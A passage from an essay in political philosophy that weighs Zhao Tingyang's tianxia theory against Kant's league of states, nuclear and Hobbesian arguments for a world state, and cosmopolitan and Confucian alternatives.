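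That danger is not Kant's whole reason, because he also does not allow a group of decent republics to force a dictatorship to join, even though its people would have more freedom to gain than to lose. Kleingeld finds a deeper reason in the autonomy of citizens. Kant's ideal state is a union of people who live under laws that they give themselves. Outsiders who impose a constitution on them, even for their own good, take that decision away from them. People can want to be rid of a dictator without wanting to live under the particular federation that offers to remove him. Kleingeld mentions revolutionary France, the Soviet Union and the United States as powers that tried and failed to impose their own version of republicanism or democracy on others.

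The argument works well for republics but less well for dictatorships. When a dictator refuses to join, the people have not been consulted, and they have no self-government for the federation to respect by staying out. Kleingeld can reply that an invasion would not give them self-government either. That may be reason enough not to invade, but people under a dictatorship still cannot choose to join until they have changed their government. Caranti sees a further problem even when a state joins willingly. Some of its citizens will object, and it is not clear how the state could join without violating their basic rights.

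The philosopher Thomas Carson accepted the conclusion that Kant avoided. In a 1988 article on what Kant should have said, which Kleingeld quotes, he argued that a world state would not need everyone's agreement, because it would be enough for the great powers, or all the nuclear powers, to agree on one and compel the rest to join. This might well be the quickest way to create one, but the compelled countries would live under terms set by whoever had the most weapons. Kleingeld regards the process as plainly despotic.

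Entry was voluntary in both Kant's congress and the Zhou system as Zhao describes it. But a member of the congress could also leave when it liked, while the Zhou king could punish a sub-state by force.

### Could a league without power keep the peace?

In 1800 the Prussian writer Friedrich Gentz raised what is still the main objection to Kant's league. He wrote that states will honour a free treaty only as long as none of them has both the will and the power to break it, which means the treaty works only while there would have been peace without it. Critics often cite the League of Nations in the 1930s, which states left when they turned to war.

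Kleingeld concedes that Kant said very little about how the league would work. She finds a partial answer in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where ministers bring their governments' complaints to a permanent congress for arbitration. Two states in a dispute would then not have to find a neutral mediator while their armies were already gathering. She also asks critics to judge a league fairly, by counting the wars it prevented or shortened as well as the more visible ones it failed to stop.

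This is a good reply to the claim that a league makes no difference, but it does not show that the difference is large. Kant also needed the league to do more than settle quarrels. He expected each period of peace to free money and attention for education and political reform. Reform would produce more republics, which would be less inclined to fight. Eventually their citizens would agree on enough principles to accept a common law backed by force. If the league gave only short breaks between wars, this process might never get far.

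The American philosopher John Rawls thought that a world of peaceful republics would not need any force above it. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999) he said he was following Kant in rejecting world government, and proposed a confederation of free and independent peoples. He expected these peoples to have no reason to fight one another. He could cite the political scientist Michael Doyle, who found that democracies do not go to war with each other, although some scholars dispute this.

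Kleingeld replies that Rawls took Kant's objections to a universal monarchy and applied them to every kind of world government. She also argues that good states would still need a judge. Kant held that even good-natured people who love justice must live in a state, and she takes his reason to be that they can sincerely disagree about what justice requires. Two decent republics could disagree in this way over the water of a shared river. Rawls's confederation might be unable to end the dispute unless it could enforce a ruling, and that power would start to make it a federation.

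Her criticism means that Rawls can't reject a world republic simply by citing Kant. He can still reject one, but he needs his own argument.

### Does Kant's peace need similar cultures?

Zhao's complaint about culture and religion confuses cultural and religious similarity with similarity of constitution. Kant does want states to have similar constitutions, since he thinks that peace will last only when all of them are republics. But being a republic may not be a condition for joining the league. Caranti lists this among the questions that scholars still dispute, and Kleingeld's summary of the 1797 congress mentions ministers from "courts and republics", which suggests that Kant expected monarchies to take part.

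Kant's main statement about likeness of culture is at 8:367. He writes that nature uses differences of language and religion to keep peoples from mixing. He admits that these differences bring mutual hatred and pretexts for war, but he thinks they also hinder a universal monarchy, which nearly every ruler would like to set up and lead. As culture develops, people come to agree more on principles, which leads to a shared understanding about peace. Kant hopes for a peace that rests on a balance between vigorous competitors, unlike the quiet of despotism, which weakens everyone's powers.

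Kant expected peace among peoples who still spoke different languages and held different faiths. He also wrote that even a nation of devils could set up a state if they were intelligent, so a good constitution can hardly depend on a particular religion. His right of hospitality applies even between peoples who share no beliefs, and he thought China and Japan had been wise to keep European traders at a distance.

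One of Kant's footnotes does help Zhao. In it, Kant calls "difference of religion" an odd expression, as odd as speaking of different moralities. He accepts that there are many historical faiths and holy books, including the Vedas and the Koran, but believes there is only one religion, valid for all people at all times. The faiths are vehicles for it that vary with time and place. Many devout Hindus and Muslims would reject this account of their beliefs. Kant could be relaxed about differences of faith partly because he assumed that they did not extend to morality, and he has much less to offer when they do.

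A stronger objection for Zhao would therefore be that Kant requires agreement on principles of right, and that these principles are more demanding than they look. For example, Kant argued that no people would ever consent to a hereditary nobility, because birth does not guarantee merit. A society that regards inherited rank as part of the natural or divine order would have to change a great deal to satisfy him. In 1795 that was as true of Prussia as of China, so Kant was not asking other societies to resemble the Europe of his time. Zhao also needs some agreement on principles, since he wants a world institution that all peoples accept.

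### How far Zhao's main charge holds

Zhao is right about the institution that Kant recommended for the near future. The congress is an association of states that any member can leave, and its officials have no authority to act for the world. Zhao's complaint about the United Nations would apply equally to it. Only the right of hospitality goes beyond relations between states.

The charge that Kant proposed only a league of states is wrong about his ideal, a world republic that would place public law above every state and eventually include every people. Zhao seems to have partly recognized this in 2006, when he remarked that the European Union had not gone as far as Kant's idea. The EU already had a common court and laws that bound its members, so an idea that goes further must be more than a league.

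Zhao could answer that a world republic is still a union of states, and Kleingeld agrees that Kant never wanted to abolish the existing states and put individuals directly under one government. But the tianxia system also has sub-states, and Zhao does not want to abolish nations either. Kant also begins from a rule about people rather than from the state. In the footnote about the universal human state, he holds that all people who can affect one another must live under some civil constitution, and he applies this rule to citizens within a state, to states, and to humanity as a whole. Kant's ideal goes further than Zhao's current proposal, because the laws of a world republic would have power behind them, while Zhao leaves enforcement open.

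Some of Kant's later followers fit Zhao's description better than Kant does. Rawls is the clearest case, because his final aim is a confederation of independent peoples. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in 1995 that Kant's principles should have led him to a federation with coercive powers. Habermas later decided that people around the world lack the common identity such a federation would need, and settled for what he called "world domestic policy without a world government". Zhao's criticism partly applies to that later position, though Habermas still wanted binding rules on matters of global concern.

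Çoban Oran and Pekcan (2017), in *"World Peace" in International Relations Thought*, treat Kant and Zhao as two cosmopolitans whose ideas of world peace can be reconciled. This is plausible for their long-term goals, because both include a common institution for all peoples. They disagree much more about how to get there. Zhao puts the world institution before the allegiance of the world's peoples. Kant thought no one should set up a world republic until those peoples wanted it, even though, as Kleingeld notes, he once guessed that this might take thousands of years.

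## Why do some thinkers hold that a world state is necessary?

Kant could wait thousands of years for a world republic because he thought peoples would make progress towards peace in the meantime. Several later thinkers have argued that humanity doesn't have that long. They argue that only a world state can achieve a goal that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding nuclear war.

"Necessary" here means necessary for a purpose, such as preventing nuclear war. A world state might be the only way to achieve that purpose and still never come into being. Wendt's thesis that a world state is inevitable, by contrast, is a prediction, and someone could accept it while thinking the result would be a disaster.

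### The domestic analogy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an early argument for the necessity of a world state, in which Dante reasoned that when two rulers of equal rank quarrel, a third with wider jurisdiction must decide between them. Since this series of judges cannot continue forever, he concluded that it must end with a universal monarch.

The domestic analogy leads to a similar place from Hobbes's account of why people need a state:

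1. People with no common power over them live in a condition of war.
2. They can leave it only by submitting to a common power.
3. States have no common power over them and live in the same condition.
4. So states can leave it only by submitting to a common power, which would be a world state.

As the legal scholar David Singh Grewal explains in *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, Hobbes held that people without a government are at war even when they aren't fighting, because he counted a known readiness to fight as war. He thought this war came more from fear than from greed. Each person has to judge for himself who is dangerous. People judge differently, and a wrong guess can be fatal, so it often seems safer to strike first. A sovereign ends this war by deciding for everyone who is dangerous and by punishing attackers.

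Kings fit this description well. Hobbes compared them to gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. They were his best example, since he doubted that individuals had ever lived this way all over the world. The historian Richard Tuck has suggested that early modern philosophers first saw anarchy among princes and then imagined individuals in the same condition.

Grewal disputes the view, held by some admirers of Hobbes, that he stopped short of a world state only because the idea was impractical in his day. The idea was already familiar, Grewal points out, because late Roman emperors and medieval popes had claimed dominion over the whole globe. On Grewal's reading, Hobbes thought the cure for civil war would cure foreign war too, because a well-ordered state calms its citizens' fears and so has little reason to attack anyone. Grewal admits that Hobbes implied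 this more often than he stated it. The theory seems too hopeful, since Britain and Germany were both fairly orderly at home when they went to war in 1914, although Grewal could answer that neither was the commonwealth Hobbes had in mind.

A more common reply is that states are less vulnerable than persons, since the weakest man can kill the strongest in his sleep but a small country can't do that to a large one. The political theorist Charles Beitz listed this among four differences between persons and states, and Sætra (2022), in *A Hobbesian Argument for World Government*, tries to answer all four. Beitz also held that persons in the state of nature are isolated, don't depend on one another and can't enforce agreements, while states have allies, trade and some means of enforcement. Sætra replies that Hobbes's state of nature already contains families, confederacies and binding promises,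 such as a captive's promise to pay a ransom. On vulnerability, he mentions nuclear weapons and adds that a state's decision-makers are as mortal as anyone else.

These answers make the two conditions look more alike, but they also weaken the case for leaving. Hobbes wanted people to give a sovereign enormous power because the alternative was so terrible. If the alternative includes families, alliances and contracts, people have less reason to accept such a sovereign. Sætra thinks serious and permanent danger is reason enough, and cites climate change and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Ukraine is an awkward example because NATO stayed out of the fighting partly to keep the war from spreading, and a world state that intervened would have run the same risk unless it had already disarmed Russia.

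### The bomb and the failure of protection

Hobbes thought subjects owe obedience to a sovereign only while he can protect them. After 1945 many people concluded that no sovereign could:

1. A state's first task is to protect its people from violent death.
2. No state, however large, can protect its people from a major nuclear attack.
3. While states keep nuclear weapons and have no authority above them, such an attack will come sooner or later.
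4. So people need an authority as wide as the danger, with the power to keep nuclear weapons out of every state's hands.

This repairs the weakest part of the domestic analogy, because states can no longer claim to keep their subjects reasonably safe.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, calls this way of thinking "nuclear one-worldism". He finds that it dominated the debate about the bomb from 1945 to about 1960 and was strongest before anyone had built a hydrogen bomb or a large arsenal. Besides Einstein, its advocates included Robert Hutchins, the president of the University of Chicago, and the columnist Dorothy Thompson. Campbell Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, writes that the campaign lasted until about 1950, when *Reader's Digest* serialised a book by the world-government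 advocate Emery Reves and a Senate subcommittee considered motions for world federalism.

The advocates disagreed about how much government the world needed. A committee in Chicago drafted a constitution for a full liberal democratic federation, while others wanted a world state whose only role would be to own the nuclear weapons. The American writer James Burnham proposed that the United States start the kind of war the others wanted to prevent, using its early monopoly of the bomb to destroy the Soviet Union and then forming a world government.

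The United States made one official attempt at international control of atomic energy, in 1946. Craig describes in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* how a State Department report proposed handing American atomic materials and know-how to a United Nations agency in stages. President Truman then asked the financier Bernard Baruch for a new version. Under Baruch's much tougher plan, the United States would give up nothing until a thorough system of inspection was in place, and no country could use its veto to protect itself from punishment. The Soviet Union already had a secret atomic project, so accepting the plan would have invited action against it. It abstained in the final vote, and the plan failed. The Americans were just as wary, and their Joint Chiefs of Staff thought even a 99 per cent guarantee against cheating was not good enough.

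Craig concludes that only a world state could persuade rivals to disarm, because nothing weaker could guarantee that nobody cheats. The episode doesn't quite support this, because both governments' refusal of a weak authority doesn't show that they would have accepted a strong one. By Craig's account, Stalin worried mainly about who would run the agency, and a more powerful agency in American hands would have worried him more.

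By 1960 Hans Morgenthau, the best-known American realist of his generation, believed that only a world state could remove the danger, but that neither superpower would accept one until they had settled their struggle for power. He therefore thought a world state was necessary but, for the time being, impossible, a position Deudney calls "tragic".

Most strategists reject the claim that nuclear war must come sooner or later. Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons are so frightening that states armed with them will not fight one another. Supporters of arms control are less confident, because an accident or a panic could start a war, but they think treaties can make deterrence stable enough. They can point out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

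Craig replies that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 nearly ended in nuclear war over an issue that did not affect the basic security of either side. Deterrence would also have to work for as long as states exist. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the annual chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one is about 90 per cent over a century but only about 37 per cent over a thousand years.

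That calculation assumes that the yearly risk never falls, but treaties might reduce it. The same calculation applies to the risk of a world state breaking down, since it would have to hold together for just as long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Waltz among those who fear that world government would lead to endless civil wars. People would still quarrel over land, religion and money, and they would have a strong reason to fight for control of the only government on earth. A common government did not prevent the American Civil War, which began in 1861 and killed more Americans than any other war.

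Craig could answer that rebels without nuclear weapons could not wipe out humanity. This is true while the world state controls its arsenal, but in a civil war some of its forces may change sides and take nuclear weapons with them. A world state could prevent this by destroying the weapons, though people would still know how to build new ones.

### Mutual restraint instead of a ruler

Deudney agrees that states must leave anarchy but denies that they need a world state to do it. In *Bounding Power* (2007) he argues that as weapons reach further, security requires government over a larger area. The Second World War overwhelmed states the size of France, and although states the size of continents could still survive it, even those are now too small to be secure.

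In the past, states usually formed when one group conquered its neighbours or when several groups united against an outside enemy. Deudney (2016), in *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, argues that both routes are now closed. Nuclear weapons make it easy to destroy a rival and very hard to conquer one, and the earth as a whole has no outside enemy. So nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy while blocking the usual ways of doing so.

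Deudney's solution is to separate world government from a world state. States would put their nuclear weapons out of everyone's reach instead of handing them to a central authority and then trying to control it. Realists often compare states to billiard balls, which can collide without much harm. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have made states more like eggs, which need a carton to protect them from one another rather than a bigger billiard ball. In his 2024 chapter, states would take apart every deployed weapon and keep only the means of rebuilding some, at heavily protected sites that other members could monitor. A leader who wanted to use a bomb would first have to rebuild one, and more than one authority would have to approve its use. Members could leave the union.

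Craig has two main objections. The first is that a few hidden bombs could decide a war, so whoever runs the system would need much of the power of a state to find and stop cheats. He also thinks Deudney's liberal order would in practice be an American one, which Russia and China would refuse to join, so its members would have to stay armed against them, much as they are now. In Craig's view, a world authority that ended the danger would have to come from a compromise among the great powers, so nobody could insist in advance that it be liberal.

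Deudney's design partly addresses cheating, because if one country rebuilt its weapons, the others could do the same. This is still deterrence, and a crisis could turn into a race to rebuild, but it would leave more time for diplomacy than missiles that arrive in under an hour. Craig is right that mutual restraint would not end the danger for good, though neither would a world state that might break up. If the goal is only to make nuclear war much less likely, a world state doesn't seem strictly necessary.

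One-worldists have generally moved toward Deudney's position. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, for example, Lewis Jones (2025) starts from the risk that a war between NATO and Russia, or between America and China, could end in mutual extermination, and proposes a "common security" arrangement among the great powers.

### Shared problems and global justice

Craig found in a 2008 survey of the field that world government had returned to mainstream scholarship after decades of neglect. He attributed its return to the end of the Cold War and to problems that states were handling badly, such as climate change, terrorism and humanitarian intervention. He treats these as collective action problems, in which everyone wants a result but would prefer that others do the work of achieving it.

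Suppose ten countries can each spend 4 to cut pollution, and each cut brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including the one that pays. If all ten pay, each comes out 6 ahead. But a country that stops paying saves 4 and loses only 1, whatever the others do. Each therefore has a reason to stop, and if they all stop, none gains anything. An authority could solve the problem by fining every country that stopped paying more than 3. Craig claims that only a world government can do this, though not that it would do so easily.

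The example supports only the weaker conclusion that a penalty is needed, and states can sometimes arrange one by treaty. As Sætra acknowledges, they cut the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. They did so through the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Climate change is much harder to address, since nearly every industry contributes to it and the costs are far higher. That may be a good reason for a climate authority with real powers, but such an authority would not need an army or a monopoly of force.

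Other writers start from what people owe one another. The political theorist Luis Cabrera made this case in *Political Theory of Global Justice* (2004), and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Every person has an equal claim to a decent life, wherever he or she was born.
2. Governments answer to their own citizens and will keep putting them first.
3. So the world's poor will get what they are owed only from institutions above the state that can overrule it.

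The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö argued in *Global Democracy* (2008) that dealing with war, global injustice and environmental damage requires a world government. He thought this government should be democratic.

Liberals usually reply that world government is neither necessary nor sufficient for such aims, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is clearly not sufficient, since many national governments have the power to help their poorest regions but don't use it. Whether it is necessary depends on how much redistribution justice requires. The European Union moves money from richer regions to poorer ones without being a state, but the sums are small compared with what Cabrera's principle would call for. Most of these liberals also want to change the present system by giving international institutions more authority over states.

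The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, adds in its *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that people harmed by a world government's policies could not escape by moving elsewhere. This is a real drawback, although it would matter less to the many poor people who can't get a visa now.

According to a reading list from the World Government Research Network, the philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2013 that a world government already exists, in a form much like the United States in its early years. If he is right, the debate is about how strong to make it.

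### Zhao's argument from disorder

Zhao has a necessity argument of his own, built on Lü Buwei's saying about the state in a disordered world and on Mozi's distrust of unions:

1. A political unit can be orderly only if the larger unit around it is orderly.
2. The world is the largest unit, and it is in disorder because nothing stands above states.
3. A union of states cannot put this right, because its members go on pursuing their own interests.
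4. So no state can be secure until there is a world institution.

Zhao argues that people who worry about "failed states" should worry more about a failed world, in which no country could succeed. He calls the United Nations "an agora without a polis", meaning a public square without a city.

Most of Zhao's argument would be familiar to a reader of Hobbes, although its sources are Chinese. Zhao calls the present world a "Hobbesian chaos", and Mozi's remedy for clashing opinions, a common leader, is also close to Hobbes's. The main difference is that Hobbes starts with frightened individuals and builds up only as far as the state, while Zhao starts with the world as a whole. Zhao therefore does not have to explain why states should be treated like persons, and Beitz's four differences do not affect his argument.

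Zhao's opening premise, that order outside a political unit is always a necessary condition for order inside it, is too strong. Switzerland stayed orderly through two world wars fought all around it. Zhao would do better to claim that no state is *safe* in a disordered world, however orderly it is inside. Nuclear weapons and climate change make that quite plausible, but then his argument depends mostly on them and becomes a version of the one that Einstein's generation made.

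His argument from Mozi also has a gap. A union of states might still bring peace even if it doesn't do so automatically. To rule that out, he would have to show that something like Kant's league or Deudney's mutual restraint must fail, and he doesn't try to.

Zhao reaches a weaker conclusion than Craig, since he wants a world institution but not a world state. Craig would say that a system like the Zhou one, with its separately armed lords, leaves the danger in place, and the centuries of war that ended with the Qin conquest support his view. The Zhou system is closer to what Deudney wants, because he also wants the parts to restrain one another, though he would not let a king keep six armies. Zhao does not think that the world institution is bound to appear, and he warns that globalisation could produce the failed world instead if it continues on its present course.

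## What follows from starting with the world instead of the state?

Zhao's argument from disorder owes a good deal to Hobbes, but his claim about standpoint is more his own. He thinks world politics has failed because people look at the world from inside their own states. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. In Western political theory, the largest political unit is the state.
2. People who reason from a state judge world affairs by that state's interests, so when states meet they can only bargain.
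3. Some problems belong to the world as a whole, and bargains between its parts do not solve them.
4. So somebody has to judge these problems from the standpoint of the whole world.

Zhao distinguishes a philosophy *of* the world from a philosophy *for* the world. A government that wants every country to copy its constitution has a philosophy of the world, but it may have chosen it to suit itself. The test of a philosophy for the world would be whether everybody benefits. The British scholar Martin Wight asked in 1966 why there was no international theory, and Zhao suggests asking why there is no world theory.

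Zhao cites chapter 54 of the *Laozi*, the founding text of Daoism, for support. The chapter's advice is to view a person from the viewpoint of a person, a family from that of a family, and so on through the village and the state to all under heaven. Zhao takes this to mean that nobody can understand the world by the standards of a state.

That is sensible advice, but it doesn't fully support Zhao's argument, because the chapter, as he quotes it, does not put the world above the other levels. It also begins with the person, who is missing from Zhao's own series of world, state and family. If it is a mistake to judge the world by the needs of a state, it should also be a mistake to judge a person by the needs of the world.

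### The United Nations and the European Union

Zhao calls the United Nations an "agora without a polis", because it gives governments a place to talk but no political community that could act on what they say. He accepts that their talks have reduced the number of wars, but he doesn't think they have reduced the number of conflicts, because each government still tries to get the most for itself and may refuse to accept another's position even when it understands it.

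Zhao thinks only slightly better of the European Union. In 2006 he called it "just a company of nations/states", whose members find it hard to put a common European interest above their own. Even if they managed it, he thought, they would have built something like a larger nation-state that competes with other regions. The EU's farm subsidies support his point, since they long helped European growers at the expense of poorer ones abroad, and Europeans could defend them as serving Europe's common interest.

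But both organisations have offices that do not fit his description. The UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General and the staff to take instructions from any government. The EU's treaties require the European Commission to promote the general interest of the Union, and citizens elect the European Parliament directly. States set up all these offices by bargaining over treaties, so people who start from the state can still create a body whose job is to look after the whole. The Secretary-General's main difficulty is a lack of power, since any of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto the Council's decisions. A new standpoint would not remove that veto unless those five governments adopted it.

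### Western thinkers who started from the world

Zhao's opening premise is wrong as a claim about the history of ideas. The Stoics, a school founded in Athens around 300 BCE, taught that all rational beings share a single city, the universe. The Roman Stoic Seneca wrote that everyone belongs to two commonwealths, the one he is born into and a much larger one that includes all gods and men. Zhao could fairly answer that this was mainly an ethical outlook and that the Stoics designed no political institution for it.

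He can't say that about Dante, whom the French philosopher Claude Lefort (2020), in *Dante's Modernity*, calls the first to imagine a universal political society under a single authority. Dante probably wrote his treatise on monarchy in 1311, when Henry VII was in Italy to be crowned emperor, but its argument is much more general than that occasion required.

In *De Monarchia*, Dante argues that just as a thumb, a hand and a whole person have different purposes, so do the individual, the family, the town, the city and the kingdom. The purposes of these groups and individuals all serve that of the human race, which is to keep the whole human capacity for understanding in use, first in thought and then in action. No single person or kingdom can do this, because nobody can know everything at once. It takes a great many people living in peace, and Dante thought that lasting peace required one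 monarch.

This is clearly a world standpoint, and a political one. Aristotle wanted a city small enough for its members to know one another, as Lefort points out, whereas Dante's society includes peoples who have never met and who keep their own customs. Unlike Zhao, Dante also names something in humanity's interest that no part of it could achieve alone. But although he starts from humanity as a whole, he argues in his second book that the right to rule the world belongs to the Roman people.

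Cloots also started from the human race, which he considered the only sovereign. Many historians ignored him or thought him deranged, but Poulsen takes him seriously in *The Political Thought of Anacharsis Cloots*. Cloots, too, had a national model, because his plan extended the institutions of revolutionary France to the world. This did not protect him when war made the revolutionaries suspicious of foreigners. Poulsen counts both Cloots and the English-born writer Thomas Paine among the victims of that suspicion. The government jailed Paine and, in 1794, guillotined Cloots.

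Zhao could make the weaker claim that such thinkers were exceptions, and that most modern scholars of international relations have started from states. That claim is much easier to defend, but it means that worldness is not a Chinese discovery and that Western thinkers could recover it from their own tradition.

### Starting from persons everywhere

Zhao's contrast between world and state leaves out moral cosmopolitans such as Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, who start from individuals, wherever they live. Rawls had asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. Beitz and Pogge extended this thought experiment from a single society to everyone on earth. Someone who didn't know whether she would be born in Norway or Niger would probably not agree that a country's oil belongs only to the people who happen to live there.

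In *Tianxia: Between Cosmopolitanism and Nationalism*, Yong Li (2025) describes two of Pogge's complaints about the present order. Whoever controls a country can borrow in its name and sell its natural resources. A dictator can therefore spend a loan on himself and leave the people to repay it, or sell the country's oil and keep the proceeds.

Bargaining between governments would not fix this, because the dictator and his lenders are both content. The people he was supposed to represent bear the loss. Zhao's world government could declare such a ruler illegitimate, but its best reason would be what he had done to particular people.

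Zhao says Chinese thought does not take the individual as the starting point of politics, because politics is about relations between people, but he denies that it neglects the individual. He also thinks a theory built on absolute individuals leads to Hobbes's war of all against all, and then to the view of the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined politics by the distinction between friend and enemy.

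This confuses two kinds of individualism. Hobbes's individuals are frightened and mostly look after themselves. Beitz and Pogge need only the claim that every person's life counts equally, which is compatible with people depending on one another for nearly everything. A woman who lives entirely for her family still counts as one person in any assessment of who has gained or lost.

### What is a world interest?

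When Confucius left the state of Jing out of the story of the lost bow, he described the loss as a moral cosmopolitan would. Zhao adds that Laozi would have left out the men as well, so that the story said only that something was lost and found. But the loss of a bow matters only because somebody wanted it, so it is hard to see why anybody should care about the loss once the men are left out.

A world interest is easiest to understand as the interests of all persons, including those whom no government represents well. When governments bargain over fishing quotas, no negotiator has a strong reason to speak for people who will want fish in 2100. Stateless refugees and minorities whose government is hostile to them are in a similar position. Zhao is right that bargaining between states neglects such people, but anyone who starts from persons everywhere would count them too.

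Much of what Zhao writes fits this account, since he speaks of "universal wellbeing" and the common happiness of all peoples. But he also insists that worldness belongs to the whole and can't be reduced to relations between its parts. Harmony is the only thing he offers that this account might not cover. In 2006 he wrote that interfering with an individual's liberty might be an unacceptable political mistake, but that damaging harmony was the first political mistake.

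Suppose a sub-state bans a small sect because its preachers anger the majority. The ban may serve the world's interest if that interest lies in harmony. But if it lies in individuals' lives, the sect's members have a complaint that keeping the peace does not resolve. Zhao's defence is that order comes first because nobody can be happy without it. That is often true, but it makes order a means to the happiness of individuals, who then need some way to report that the order is failing them.

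Zhao's series runs from the world to the state and stops at the family, so individuals have no obvious way to make claims of their own. The Zhou system did let people move to another state, which could protect a man who had offended his lord. It would do much less for a daughter whose father would not let her leave the house, because the family is the smallest unit and he speaks for it. Even Kant's limited right of hospitality belongs to the individual traveller. Zarrow finds that Zhao's account of the modern world also leaves out people whose loyalties or lives do not fit neatly inside one nation, including migrants and stateless refugees.

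It is also unclear who may state the world's interest. Zhao thinks a world institution would do better than international democracy, and cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The difficulty can be seen in a vote by three countries on three plans for a shared river:

| Country | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dam | Canal | Treaty |
| B | Canal | Treaty | Dam |
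| C | Treaty | Dam | Canal |

Suppose two of three countries prefer a dam to a canal, two prefer the canal to a treaty, and two prefer the treaty to the dam. Whichever plan they adopt, a majority would prefer another. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, every method of turning individual rankings into a common ranking violates at least one of a few modest conditions, such as the condition that no single voter dictates the result.

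The theorem does not help Zhao much, because it applies equally to wise officials who try to infer what the world wants from the same rankings. They could do better if they also knew how strongly each country felt, but voters could supply that information too. Otherwise the officials can fall back on their own judgment, but then they are defining the world's interest themselves.

Rulers have used that freedom. Zhao mentions a letter a Manchu king sent to the Ming emperor before declaring war on him. The king wrote that nature had created everything in the world, that none of it was the emperor's private property, and that Heaven would give all under heaven to someone of greater virtue. Zhao takes the letter as evidence that the theory was open to every nation, but it is equally good evidence that a conqueror can claim to act for the world.

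### Other Chinese starting points

Some Confucian philosophers start from tianxia but give states a larger role than Zhao does. Li, who teaches at Wuhan University, calls tianxia a "statist cosmopolitanism", in which states remain the basic members of the world order but pursue peace and development for everyone. He adapts the term from the political theorist Lea Ypi, who thinks states are the best means to global equality because people are more easily moved to fight injustice alongside their fellow citizens.

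Li's version is much less egalitarian than Ypi's. She treats all states as equals, whereas he thinks morally superior states should lead the others under tianxia. He also thinks tianxia requires that people have enough to live on, not equal shares. He quotes a passage in the *Book of Rites* about an ideal society that provides for the old, finds work for the able-bodied and looks after widows, orphans and the disabled. Suppose people need 4,000 dollars a year to live decently, and everyone in one country has 5,000 while everyone in another has 50,000. Li's tianxia would require no transfer between them, but Ypi's equality probably would.

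Li bases much of this on the work of Tongdong Bai, Daniel Bell and Wang Pei, who defend a hierarchy of states. Bai holds that people may put their own state first, much as Confucians allow them to love their own family most. This seems a fair reading of the Confucian tradition. Li concludes that tianxia is conceptually closer to nationalism than to cosmopolitanism. This is awkward for Zhao, because it allows the national preference that he blames for the failure of the United Nations. Zhao can reply that these are other people's theories, and Li accepts that Zhao's own version seems to imply some equality among the world's parts.

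Critics suspect that even the more egalitarian versions of tianxia keep a nation at the centre. Debray told Zhao that everyone thinks in more national terms than they realise, and asked whether tianxia was just an idealised Middle Kingdom laid over the rest of the world. Zarrow argues that, historically, each tianxia was defined by the state that claimed it.

Xu Jilin is the best test of this criticism because he has tried hard to avoid the problem. Xu (2018) acknowledges in *The New Tianxia* that the traditional idea placed China's central plains in the middle of the world, and he wants a new version without any centre or hierarchy. His critics answer that he still contrasts an open and peaceful Chinese civilisation, unchanged in essence for five thousand years, with a nationalist West. Although he rejects nationalism, he also still gives one nation the leading part, describing China as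 the bearer of Hegel's "World Spirit", with a responsibility for the entire world.

Zhao answers such suspicions by saying that Kant's perpetual peace was not a narrowly German project either. That is a good reply to anyone who dismisses tianxia because it comes from China, but it does not excuse his habit of comparing an ideal version of the Zhou with the actual United Nations, which makes the Chinese standpoint look wider than it was. Without that comparison, he could still recommend judging politics from the standpoint of the world, but he could no longer present this as something China had and the West lacked.

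The reformer Kang Youwei (1858–1927) instead opens his *Datong shu*, or "Book of Great Unity", with the suffering of living beings, which he blames on the boundaries that divide them, including those of nation, class, race, sex and family. He proposed a world without political borders under one democratic central government, with rectangular administrative districts in place of countries. According to the Chinese Text Project, the ideas appeared in his lecture notes from 1884, but the complete book came out only in 1935, after his death.

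Kang would have abolished two of the three levels in Zhao's series, the state and the family. Zarrow suggests that Kang's plan is perhaps the more logical of the two, since a world without nations leaves the world system no rivals, but adds that it has little room for distinct cultures. Kang also wanted to merge the races into one and assumed that the darker ones were inferior, so a sincere concern for the whole world can coexist with seeing many of its people as a defect to remove.

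Kaminski (2024) pairs Kang's book with *A Modern Utopia* by the English novelist H. G. Wells, another plan for a unified world from the years before the First World War. Thinkers in both China and Europe could evidently start with the world instead of the state.

### Does the standpoint change the institutions?

If starting from the world led to particular institutions, these thinkers should roughly agree about what to do with states. They don't.

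| Thinker | Starting point | What happens to states |
|---|---|---|
| Dante | The purpose of the human race | Kingdoms and cities continue under one monarch |
| Cloots | The sovereignty of the human race | Abolished |
| Kang | Suffering caused by boundaries | Abolished and replaced by districts |
| Zhao | The world as a whole | They run their domestic affairs under a world institution |
| Pogge | Individuals everywhere | They share their powers with bodies above and below them |

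Zhao arrives at arrangements rather similar to Pogge's, although they start in different places. Like Kang, he starts from a concern for the whole world, but the two disagree about whether countries should exist. Zarrow reports that Zhao, in his later book, would keep national sovereignty but limit it with a "world sovereignty" over questions that affect all of humanity. A federalist who started from states could propose the same division of powers. Li reports that Zhao has described tianxia as more a moral vision than a political one, and it doesn't seem to imply any particular institutional design.

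Starting with the world changes how we judge vetoes and refusals to join. If a rule about nuclear materials is a contract between states, a government that dislikes it can decline to sign. If we start with the world, the government has to justify refusing, because an accident or a theft could harm people far away who had no say in the decision. This is an objection to the Security Council veto, to Kant's congress, which any member could leave, and to Zhao's own promise that joining would be voluntary. But someone who starts with individuals everywhere can reach the same conclusion, because fallout harms people on both sides of a border. Starting with individuals also gives a clearer reason to let those people bring complaints in their own names.

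## Can a world order include everyone without converting anyone?

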